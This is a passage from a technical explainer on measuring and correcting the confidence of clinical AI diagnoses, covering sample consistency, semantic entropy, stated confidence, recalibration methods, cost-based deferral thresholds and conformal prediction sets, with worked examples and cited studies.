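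Models' errors overlap less in some tasks. In *CGBench* (2025), a test of clinical genetics, models that were wrong tended to give very different answers. Its tasks include assigning detailed evidence codes, which can be wrong in more ways than an answer to a four-option question, so disagreement may be a better warning there. Even in that test, the reasoning models' answers were strongly correlated. Agents often write free-text advice, which can also be wrong in many ways, but none of these studies measured shared errors in clinical agents' advice.

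### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the agent's diagnosis of pulmonary embolism has an 80% chance of being right, and a second, equally accurate model agrees. If the question is yes or no and the models err independently, the probability that both are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If they share half of their errors, as in the middle column of the earlier table, it is 86%. If they share all of them, it is still 80%. A hospital can estimate how much the errors overlap by running both models on its own labeled cases and counting how often they are wrong together.

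If a panel reviews only the agent's finished case file, even models from different companies could agree for the same bad reason. For example, if the woman's record omits a drug that raises the risk of clots, every model reads the same incomplete record. To detect the omission, at least one model would have to question the patient or search the pharmacy records itself.

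## Repeated sampling and agreement among answers

Repeated sampling gives the same case to one model several times, rather than to a panel of different models, and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible error. The method needs only the text of the answers, so a hospital can use it with closed reasoning models that do not provide token probabilities. Agreement measures how strongly the model favors an answer, but a strongly favored answer can still be wrong.

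### Sample consistency

The simplest version, sample consistency, has four steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the model $N$ times, each time in a new conversation and at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply.
3. Count the replies that give each answer.
4. Return the most common answer, with its share of the $N$ replies as the confidence.

Suppose the agent's model diagnoses the woman with chest pain ten times from the same case file. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism in seven replies, acute coronary syndrome in two and pneumonia in one. The method returns pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.7.

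In multiple-choice tests, researchers can also reshuffle the options before each reply, so that a model's tendency to pick the first option does not look like confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, samples ten answers per question this way.

### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers need another step, because "PE" and "a clot in the lung" have to count as the same diagnosis. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how they spread over the groups. The usual procedure is:

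1. Sample $N$ answers and put the first one in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with a member of each existing group. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement implies another, makes each comparison in both directions.
3. Add the answer to a group if each statement implies the other. If no group fits, start a new one.
4. When every answer has a group, compute the entropy from the group sizes $n_j$:

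$$H = -\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\ln\frac{n_j}{N}$$

The comparison runs in both directions because a specific answer implies a general one but not the reverse. "Pulmonary embolism in both lungs" implies "pulmonary embolism", but a patient with an embolism may have it in only one lung. Some researchers use the language model itself to compare its answers. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each gave 15 answers to every question about an image, and each model then classified which of its own answers matched.

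For the woman's ten diagnoses, the three terms of the sum are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. The table compares this split with others. Its last column converts entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 for a question with five options, using the formula in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

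| How ten answers split | Agreement | Entropy (nats) | $1 - H/\ln 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.20 |

Agreement is the same whether ten answers split 7–3 or 7–2–1, while entropy also reflects how the minority answers split. The two scores can rank cases differently. A 5–5 split between two diagnoses has lower agreement than a 7–2–1 split, which suggests less confidence, but also lower entropy, which suggests more. The woman's diagnosis gets a confidence of 0.70 from agreement and 0.50 from the entropy formula, and neither formula gives the probability that the diagnosis is correct.

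If the provider returns token probabilities, a developer can weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of counting them. Only the counting version, called discrete semantic entropy, works with closed models.

### What the spread measures

As the number of samples grows, agreement on an answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer to the same prompt at the same temperature. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this probability from the probability that the answer is correct, although the two tend to rise together.

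Every reply comes from the same network, so the spread among replies is also not a posterior over weights. Some developers nevertheless describe high semantic entropy as epistemic uncertainty. A gap in the model's knowledge can cause disagreement. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes confabulation, in which a model that lacks the relevant knowledge gives arbitrary and incompatible answers to the same question. Repeated sampling can detect confabulation, but it cannot distinguish it from disagreement caused by ambiguous findings.

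A mistake the model has learned causes no disagreement, because the model repeats it. Suppose the woman has a tear in the wall of the aorta, which can also raise D-dimer, but all ten replies give pulmonary embolism as the diagnosis. The agreement is 1 and the entropy is 0, as they would be for ten correct replies.

### Temperature

Raising the sampling temperature, which the developer chooses, lowers the agreement among answers even though the model is unchanged. For a single-token answer, the softmax formula gives the size of the effect. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, the expected agreement on the leading diagnosis is 70%. It rises to 91% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 52% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the replies are nearly always identical, so the method can't measure uncertainty.

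Even a low temperature leaves some variation in longer answers, because early random choices affect the text that follows. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that answers varied substantially in wording between runs at a temperature of 0.2, though different wording does not always mean a different diagnosis. Developers cannot always choose the temperature. Han and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for all their models because the reasoning models could not be run at any other value.

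### Number of samples

If a model gives a particular diagnosis 70% of the time, its share of ten sampled replies typically differs from 70% by about 14 percentage points by chance, and its share of fifty replies by about 6. A diagnosis that the model gives 10% of the time will be absent from about one in three sets of ten replies. Even if all ten replies are identical, the model could plausibly still give another answer up to about a quarter of the time.

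Another problem with entropy is that counting answers in a small sample tends to underestimate it. If three answers have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats, but the estimate from ten samples averages 0.69. *SENECA* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating the probability of answers that have not yet appeared.

Researchers mostly use 10 to 20 samples. For Gemini 3 Pro, Han and colleagues found that the correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.35 with 5 samples to about 0.5 with 15, and they judged about 10 to be enough. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but they do not make the model itself more accurate.

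### Errors in grouping

Semantic entropy depends on grouping replies correctly by meaning. Suppose ten replies about the starting dose of a blood thinner split into six for 10 mg twice a day and four for 5 mg twice a day. The correct entropy is 0.67 nats. If the program judges the two doses equivalent, it puts all ten replies in one group and reports an entropy of 0, so a dangerous disagreement looks like complete certainty. Separating replies that mean the same thing raises the entropy. If the program had split the woman's seven embolism replies into four that said "PE" and three that said "pulmonary embolism", her entropy would have been 1.28 nats instead of 0.80.

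Errors like the one with the doses are a particular risk when a program compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Li and Du point out that two statements on the same topic can have highly similar embeddings even if they contradict each other. Natural language inference models check directly whether one statement implies another, but they also make mistakes.

The order of the answers can also change the entropy. Suppose a program judges answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C. If it starts with B, all three answers join one group and the entropy is 0. If it starts with A and compares later answers only with A, C gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du avoid this by giving each answer a degree of membership in several groups. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) groups embeddings into compact clusters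 that a developer can inspect. This method detected errors about as well as grouping by implication, though contradictory doses would remain a concern. A clinical system could sensibly add a simple rule that compares drug names, numbers and units separately.

### Token probability and stated confidence

Both alternatives to sampling require less computation, because a single run provides the token probabilities of an answer, and asking the model to state its confidence takes at most one extra question.

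Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong. The AUROC of stated confidence for distinguishing right from wrong answers ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The probability of the chosen letter distinguished them much better, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when this probability was above the best threshold and 66% of the time when it was below.

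That threshold was close to 100%, so the token probabilities ranked answers well but were not calibrated. The researchers also had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not provide token probabilities at the time.

An earlier comparison, carried out in 2024 and published in 2025, also included repeated sampling. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on 723 questions about diagnosis and treatment. The questions came from licensing exams, published case reports and scenarios that physicians wrote for the study. The models answered in free text, and physicians graded the answers. The researchers drew 15 answers per question and measured agreement in two ways, by comparing embeddings and by having GPT-4 count how many answers matched the most common one.

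Repeated sampling was generally the best method for identifying wrong diagnoses. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.79 with embedding similarities and 0.66 to 0.74 with GPT-4's counts. The counts were better calibrated, because the embedding similarities nearly all fell between 0.8 and 1. Stated confidence was almost always too high, but it sometimes identified wrong diagnoses better than repeated sampling did, for example with Llama 3.

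Nearly every method worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. One likely reason is that a patient may have several acceptable treatments, so a model can vary its answer without being wrong, or repeat a reasonable choice that differs from the answer key. The tested models are now two or more generations old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

The two studies seem to disagree about token probabilities because they used them differently. When the answer is a single letter and the model writes no reasoning, the letter's probability equals the share of answers that would give that letter if the model were sampled indefinitely at a temperature of 1. One run therefore gives the exact value that fifteen runs can only estimate. In free text, token probabilities also depend on the choice of words, so averaging them mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the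 diagnosis. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the final letter's probability reflects only that one line of reasoning, whereas repeated sampling covers several.

### A contrary result on research abstracts

In MedBayes-Lite, Hossain and colleagues also tested a generative model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 200 questions from each of three sets. The model answered with only a label or letter. "Harmful errors" are again wrong answers to high-severity questions with a confidence of at least 0.8.

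| Questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Sample consistency | 52.5% | 0.445 | 0.360 |
| | Semantic entropy | 52.5% | 0.417 | 0.345 |
| | Stated confidence | 65.0% | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| MedQA | Sample consistency | 68.5% | 0.307 | 0.265 |
| | Stated confidence | 69.0% | 0.167 | 0.260 |
| MedMCQA | Sample consistency | 49.5% | 0.484 | 0.115 |
| | Stated confidence | 48.0% | 0.355 | 0.125 |

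On PubMedQA, the expected calibration error was 0.445 for sample consistency and 0.167 for stated confidence. The model was right about half the time, but if agreement exceeded accuracy at every level of agreement, its repeated answers agreed about 97% of the time. Its uncertainty still distinguished wrong answers from right ones well, with an AUROC of 0.78, so most of the problem was that its confidence was too high overall.

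A little under half of the gap in ECE between the two methods comes from a difference in accuracy. The methods scored different sets of answers, and accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher with stated confidence. At that higher accuracy, an average agreement of 97% would have produced an ECE of about 0.32.

MedQA gives a fairer comparison because accuracy was almost equal. Stated confidence again had a much lower ECE but produced almost the same number of harmful errors. The model apparently stated values in the mid-80s on average, while its repeated answers agreed nearly every time. The lower stated values reduced the ECE but did not keep wrong answers below the 0.8 threshold.

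### Why the studies differ

In both the 2024 comparison and the Qwen experiment, the spread of repeated answers ranked errors fairly well, and the AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen is within the range of the earlier study. The two differ on calibration, which depends heavily on the form of the answer.

PubMedQA allows only yes, no or maybe, so a model can easily give the same wrong answer every time, whereas free-text diagnoses can differ in many more ways. A test outside medicine supports this explanation. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they tried. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.26 to 0.38 on science questions with four options and 0.52 to 0.59 on mathematics problems whose answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999.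 The questions differed in subject as well as format, so format may not explain the whole difference.

Written reasoning probably matters too. Most models in the 2024 comparison reasoned before answering, so their reasoning could differ from run to run. Qwen had to give its label immediately, and a network often puts nearly all its probability on one label. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the ECE on the science questions from 0.30 to 0.22. However, reasoning also made the model more accurate, and its effect on the link between agreement and correctness was uncertain.

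A developer can't assume that either agreement among sampled answers or the model's stated confidence is better calibrated than the other. Ding compared them on 50 science questions and found an expected calibration error of 0.30 for agreement and 0.32 for stated confidence. Stated confidence could be read from only 39 of the replies.

### Ultrasound cases

Han and colleagues give the most useful clinical comparison on recent models, although the models did not act as agents. They used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society, each with images and a short history, and drew 20 answers per case from four models. Each answer included a stated confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers also calculated a combined score for each answer by multiplying its share of the replies by its average stated confidence, then selected the answer with the highest score. If 12 of 20 replies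 choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

In the table, accuracy is that of the majority vote, and the stated confidence comes from the first reply alone.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
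| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

Agreement was clearly better than stated confidence for ranking Gemini 3 Pro's errors, but not for the other models. For GPT-4o, the oldest and least accurate of the four, agreement was not reliably better than guessing. With 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance.

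The combined score had the lowest ECE for all four models in the table. Some of that improvement comes from multiplying agreement by a number below 1, which always lowers it and so helps any overconfident model. The entropy formula in the earlier table also gives a lower confidence than agreement does when at least six in ten answers agree. That formula reduced the ECE for every model, to 0.119 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.140 for GPT-5, but barely changed the AUROC. Han and colleagues devised the combined score on the same 94 cases they tested it on, so it needs a test on new cases.

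### Stated confidence in newer models

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After answering each question, the models rated their certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
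| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are much smaller than those from the ultrasound cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.060 on the exam questions and 0.340 on the ultrasound cases. The prompts differed, but the model's accuracy differed far more. On the exam questions, its average confidence must have been between 83% and 95%, because an ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On the ultrasound cases, its first reply was right only 49% of the time, yet its average confidence was about 83% if it was overconfident throughout. A model whose stated confidence is always roughly 85% looks well calibrated on questions it mostly answers correctly, so a low ECE on those questions does not guarantee that its confidence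 will fall when the cases become harder.

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis on a five-point scale. Each model's ratings averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 over 318 cases and hardly varied from case to case. The models agreed with dermatologists more often when their ratings were higher, but a rule that referred patients when the rating was low would have missed the cases that dermatologists found uncertain.

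A model can also state a distribution over possible answers instead of one percentage. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, on 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures. The models assigned a likelihood to each of seven brain regions where the seizure might have started, and the researchers calculated confidence from the entropy of those likelihoods.

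This entropy is calculated from the likelihoods a model states, whereas semantic entropy is calculated from the answers it gives across runs. If a model assigns three regions 60%, 30% and 10% in each of five runs, the stated likelihoods have an entropy of 0.90 nats, but the sampled answers have an entropy of 0 because the leading region never changes. In the epilepsy test, the researchers used repeated sampling only to select an answer, taking the response closest to the median of five. Average confidence was 35% higher than with a simple prompt, and Brier scores improved. The best performance was still modest, with GPT-4 reaching an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 53%, compared with 47% and 49% for two clinicians and 38% for always choosing the most common region.

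### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions meant to trigger a familiar but wrong response. In one, a patient taking a blood thinner seems to have typical signs of bleeding in the brain, but the question also states that the patient has no brain. About half of the questions let the reader ask for more information instead of acting. Among the models tested, which were available in December 2024, the best four (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1) answered 48% to 52% correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%.

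Each model answered every question 15 times, and its answers agreed with each other much more often than they were correct. For 40% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs. For another 45%, it was right in at least 11. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

The sampling method may have exaggerated the problem. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could and varied only the patient's age, by up to ten days. Such a small change would leave most answers the same, so for models run at temperature zero, the test measured sensitivity to an irrelevant detail more than the spread of possible answers. The questions still show how one misleading cue can produce the same error repeatedly.

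Wind and colleagues found a similar result in a radiology test that used real sampling, mostly with 20 answers per question. Across 34 open-weight models, the average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. About two-thirds of the harmful errors had a confidence of at least 80%. When the models received a report from an agent that searched a radiology reference, the two averages were closer, at 96.8% and 93.0%. These reports made the models more accurate but made repeated answers less useful as a warning. Taking the majority of the repeated answers changed the error rates by less than one percentage point.

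In Ding's audit, the larger GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. Its average agreement on the science questions was 89%, and its majority answer was right 48% of the time. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. These figures imply that a rule accepting every majority answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted about 83% of the correct ones and 71% of the wrong ones.

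On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was also confidently wrong for every person who tried the question, even though they wrote their own prompts. Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller check of newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. These are general science questions, and no comparable clinical test covers the leading models of late 2026.

Consistent answers do not imply sound reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical decisions and scored how faithful their reasoning was. Across 900 observations, more consistent answers came with less faithful reasoning (correlation −0.47), and this held for all six models. The study suggests that a model that keeps giving the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut. Easy questions could also contribute to the correlation if models answer them consistently without much reasoning.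 Pairs of models agreed on 81% of the answers, but on average only 9% of the clinical concepts they cited were the same.

### Cost and use in an agent

Repeated sampling multiplies the time and tokens used for each case. In the ultrasound study, one answer from GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average, and 20 answers took 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens per case. GPT-4o took two minutes for 20 answers. Developers can run the samples in parallel to save time, but this doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Stopping early when the first few answers agree does, but cases where the model repeats the same error then get the fewest samples.

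Measuring agreement for an agent also requires choosing which outputs to compare. Repeating only the final diagnosis bases every answer on the same case information, so the answers can agree even when that information is wrong or incomplete. Repeating the whole trajectory gathers the information again each time but takes far more computation.

Measuring agreement needs particular care when each answer is a list of diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes an agent system that draws several samples for one patient, each with its own list of possible diagnoses. The system pools all the entries, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, it sends the case to a supervising component for review.

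Pooling the diagnoses from all samples can make long lists look like disagreement. Suppose five samples all list pulmonary embolism, heart attack and pneumonia. The 15 entries fall evenly into three groups, so the entropy is as high as three groups allow, even though the samples agree completely. Comparing only the first diagnosis on each list would avoid this error but ignore disagreement about the others. A developer could also count two samples as agreeing only if they name the same diagnoses in the same order.

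## Recalibration, deferral thresholds and prediction sets

The harm a mistake would cause determines whether agreement of 0.7 or a stated confidence of 80% is enough to act on. A hospital can derive its deferral threshold from that harm, but only after correcting any scores that don't match the actual error rate.

### The deferral rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's advice is right, $C_e$ the cost of acting on wrong advice, and $C_d$ the cost of passing the case to a clinician, mainly in time and delay. Answering costs $(1-p)\,C_e$ on average, so the system should answer only if

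$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_d}{C_e}$$

If an error does 20 times as much harm as a deferral, the system should answer only when the agent's confidence exceeds 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The agent stated only 80% for the woman with chest pain, so a doctor should decide. If the agent states just over 0.95 but answers at that level are right only 80% of the time, the system will still answer, and the average harm will be 0.2 × 20 = 4 times that of deferring.

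The rule assumes that the clinician gets the deferred case right. If the clinician would be wrong in 3% of such cases, the expected loss from deferring is 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6, and the threshold falls to 0.92. Different mistakes also need different thresholds, because missing an embolism can kill the patient, while an unnecessary scan wastes money and exposes the patient to some radiation.

### What temperature scaling can and can't correct

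Temperature scaling leaves a classifier's answers unchanged, because the highest raw score for a case stays the highest. It also hardly changes how different cases rank by confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that no strictly increasing correction of a single confidence value can change the available trade-offs between the error rate and the share of cases answered, because such a correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

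With three or more options, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose one case has raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1.2, 0 and −10. Their leading answers have probabilities of 0.79 and 0.77 at a temperature of 1, but 0.58 and 0.64 at a temperature of 2. Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. In the MedBayes-Lite tests, temperature scaling changed the area under the risk-coverage curve by at most 0.006.

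In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on general questions with several reward schemes, then looked for a confidence threshold above which 75% of its answers to MedQA medical exam questions would be correct. Overall accuracy was 57% to 59%. The version rewarded only for correct answers was 66.6% accurate at its highest confidence, so no threshold met the target. Temperature scaling narrowed its confidences to between 0.38 and 0.62 but left the 66.6% unchanged.

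Their own scheme rewards the model most for confident correct answers and penalizes it most for confident wrong ones, with each reward or penalty set by how the answer's confidence ranks among the others. That version reached 78.9% accuracy but answered only 3% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 38, so chance alone typically moves the accuracy by 7 percentage points. The 75% accuracy target was also lenient. If an error is at least four times as bad as a deferral, answering at that accuracy is no better than deferring.

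Temperature scaling can also leave confidence too high. If every confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, no temperature can make them match, and the expected calibration error (ECE) stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy. Shen observed this in eight of 22 combinations of small open-weight models and question sets; none of the question sets were medical. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the questions correctly in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its ECE therefore could not fall below 0.276, and temperature scaling brought it to 0.283.

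Platt scaling, which fits a second number to shift the log-odds up or down, reduced the same error to 0.060. It had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of the 22 combinations, and temperature scaling was slightly better in six.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level on labeled cases. It doesn't assume a formula relating the two, but it requires that a higher confidence never gets a lower value. When a level has lower observed accuracy than the level below it, the algorithm merges the two levels. The table shows an invented example with 40 cases.

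| Stated confidence | Right answers | Observed accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Accuracy was lower at confidence 0.8 than at 0.7, so isotonic regression gives both levels their combined accuracy of 14 in 20, and a threshold can no longer separate them. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one. It had a similar ECE to Platt scaling but left fewer thresholds to choose from.

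*A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* compares the three corrections on an image model that looks for the parasites of a skin disease on microscope slides. Sensitivity is the share of infected slides that the model flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected slides that it clears.

| Correction | ECE | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
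|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.983 | 88.1% | 100% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.156 | 0.983 | 88.1% | 100% |
| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.983 | 100% | 0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.023 | 0.978 | 98.6% | 55.6% |

Temperature scaling worsened calibration and changed no decisions. Platt scaling improved calibration, but the system then flagged every slide as infected. About 94% of the slides were infected, and the correction apparently raised all the probabilities above the unchanged threshold. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to reset the threshold, preferably based on how serious false positives and false negatives are.

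### How many labeled cases a hospital needs

A correction that estimates more quantities needs more labeled cases. Suppose 200 labeled cases have similar confidences and a true accuracy of 80%. Chance typically moves their observed accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, and temperature scaling can use all 200 to fit its one number. Isotonic regression with five equal steps has only 40 cases per step, so chance typically moves each step by 6.3 points, and the method would need about 1,000 cases to be as precise. As a rough guide, temperature or Platt scaling therefore needs a few hundred cases, and isotonic regression needs a thousand or more. Shen fitted all three on 200 questions. Researchers often have far more, and *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) used 12,000 to 15,000 examples to fit temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

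The cases should come from the hospital that will use the system. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, three classifiers of eye photographs had an ECE of about 0.02 on the data used to develop them. On photographs from elsewhere, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points.

Proving that a threshold is safe takes more cases than fitting a correction. Shen counts the errors among the labeled cases above a threshold and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence. To meet the 5% error rate in the example with costs of 20 to 1, a hospital would need 59 cases above the threshold with no errors, or 93 with one error. If it picks the best of 20 candidate thresholds, it needs 117 cases with no errors instead of 59, because one of the candidates may look good by luck.

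With 200 labeled questions and a permitted error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations met these requirements. Qwen2.5-14B qualified on school science while answering 99.8% of the questions, and 8.1% of its answers were wrong. It also qualified on TruthfulQA, where it answered 43.6% of the questions and 14.2% of those answers were wrong. No combination qualified at a permitted error rate of 10%.

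### Abstention in diagnosis from medical texts

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of deferral scores on clinical text. Its models were fine-tuned encoders, so the results don't cover generative models or agents. One task was to predict death from the notes of 34,692 hospital patients in the MIMIC-III database. Another was to assign any of 50 common diagnosis codes to the records of 61,265 patients in MIMIC-IV. A third was to choose one of 363 diagnoses for an outpatient visit, using 9 million records from a large European city. Five smaller datasets, with 190 to 557 people each, concerned depression and anxiety.

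The simplest score was the highest class probability. Three others summarized 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes by their averaged probability, variance or mutual information. Density scores measured how far a record's internal representation lay from those of the training cases. Hybrid scores combined a density score with the class probability.

The table shows how well each score identified the cases to defer, when up to half of the cases could be deferred. A value of 1 means perfect selection, 0 is equivalent to random selection, and a negative value is worse than random.

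| Score | Death in MIMIC-III | Outpatient diagnosis | Codes in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Dropout, averaged probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Dropout, variance | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.49 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Density (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Density (robust estimate, RDE) | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
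| Hybrid (HUQ-RDE) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid (HUQ2-DDU) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Dropout was the best choice for predicting death and worse than random for assigning codes. The hybrids were never far from the best, but they need labeled cases to tune the mix. Entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities both had −0.27 for predicting death. That is probably a calculation error, because with two classes both scores rank cases in the same order as the highest probability, which had 0.38. On the five small datasets, results varied so much between training runs that most differences mean little.

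For outpatient visits, deferring the 40% of cases with the highest HUQ-RDE scores raised accuracy by 15%. If these are percentage points, accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 72% to about 87%. The deferred cases would then have included nearly three-quarters of all errors, but the model would have answered about half of the deferred cases correctly. A 13% error rate on the answered cases would still be too high if an error did 20 times as much harm as a deferral. A stricter threshold would defer more cases, as the MedBayes-Lite layer did when it avoided most harmful errors by answering very few questions.

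When a record can have several codes, the system can defer individual codes instead of the whole record. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that this improved accuracy much more than deferring whole records. The F1 score, which also counts missed codes, rose when the system deferred up to 10% of its decisions but dropped at higher rates. The probabilities of different codes were on different scales, so a single threshold discarded too many correct codes.

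### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a yes-or-no decision to answer. Its user chooses $\alpha$, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right diagnosis. With repeated sampling as the source of the scores, the procedure is:

1. Collect $n$ labeled cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Sample ten answers for each case and find the share that gives the right diagnosis. The case's score is 1 minus this share.
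3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, sample ten answers, calculate 1 minus the share for each diagnosis, and put every diagnosis at or below the threshold in the set.

Suppose a hospital has nine labeled cases and wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time. The right diagnosis had shares of 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the scores are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The cutoff is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.8. A diagnosis therefore enters the set if at least two of the ten answers give it. For the woman with chest pain, seven answers give embolism, two give acute coronary syndrome and one gives pneumonia, so her set contains the first two diagnoses.

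At a target of 90%, the threshold is the ninth score, which is 1 because in one of the nine cases the model never gave the right diagnosis. Every diagnosis then qualifies, even those that no answer mentioned. A target of 95% needs at least 19 labeled cases. If a classifier provides probabilities, the score is 1 minus the probability of the right diagnosis, and the other steps are the same. A set built this way is empty if no diagnosis reaches the required probability, and an empty set is a reason to defer.

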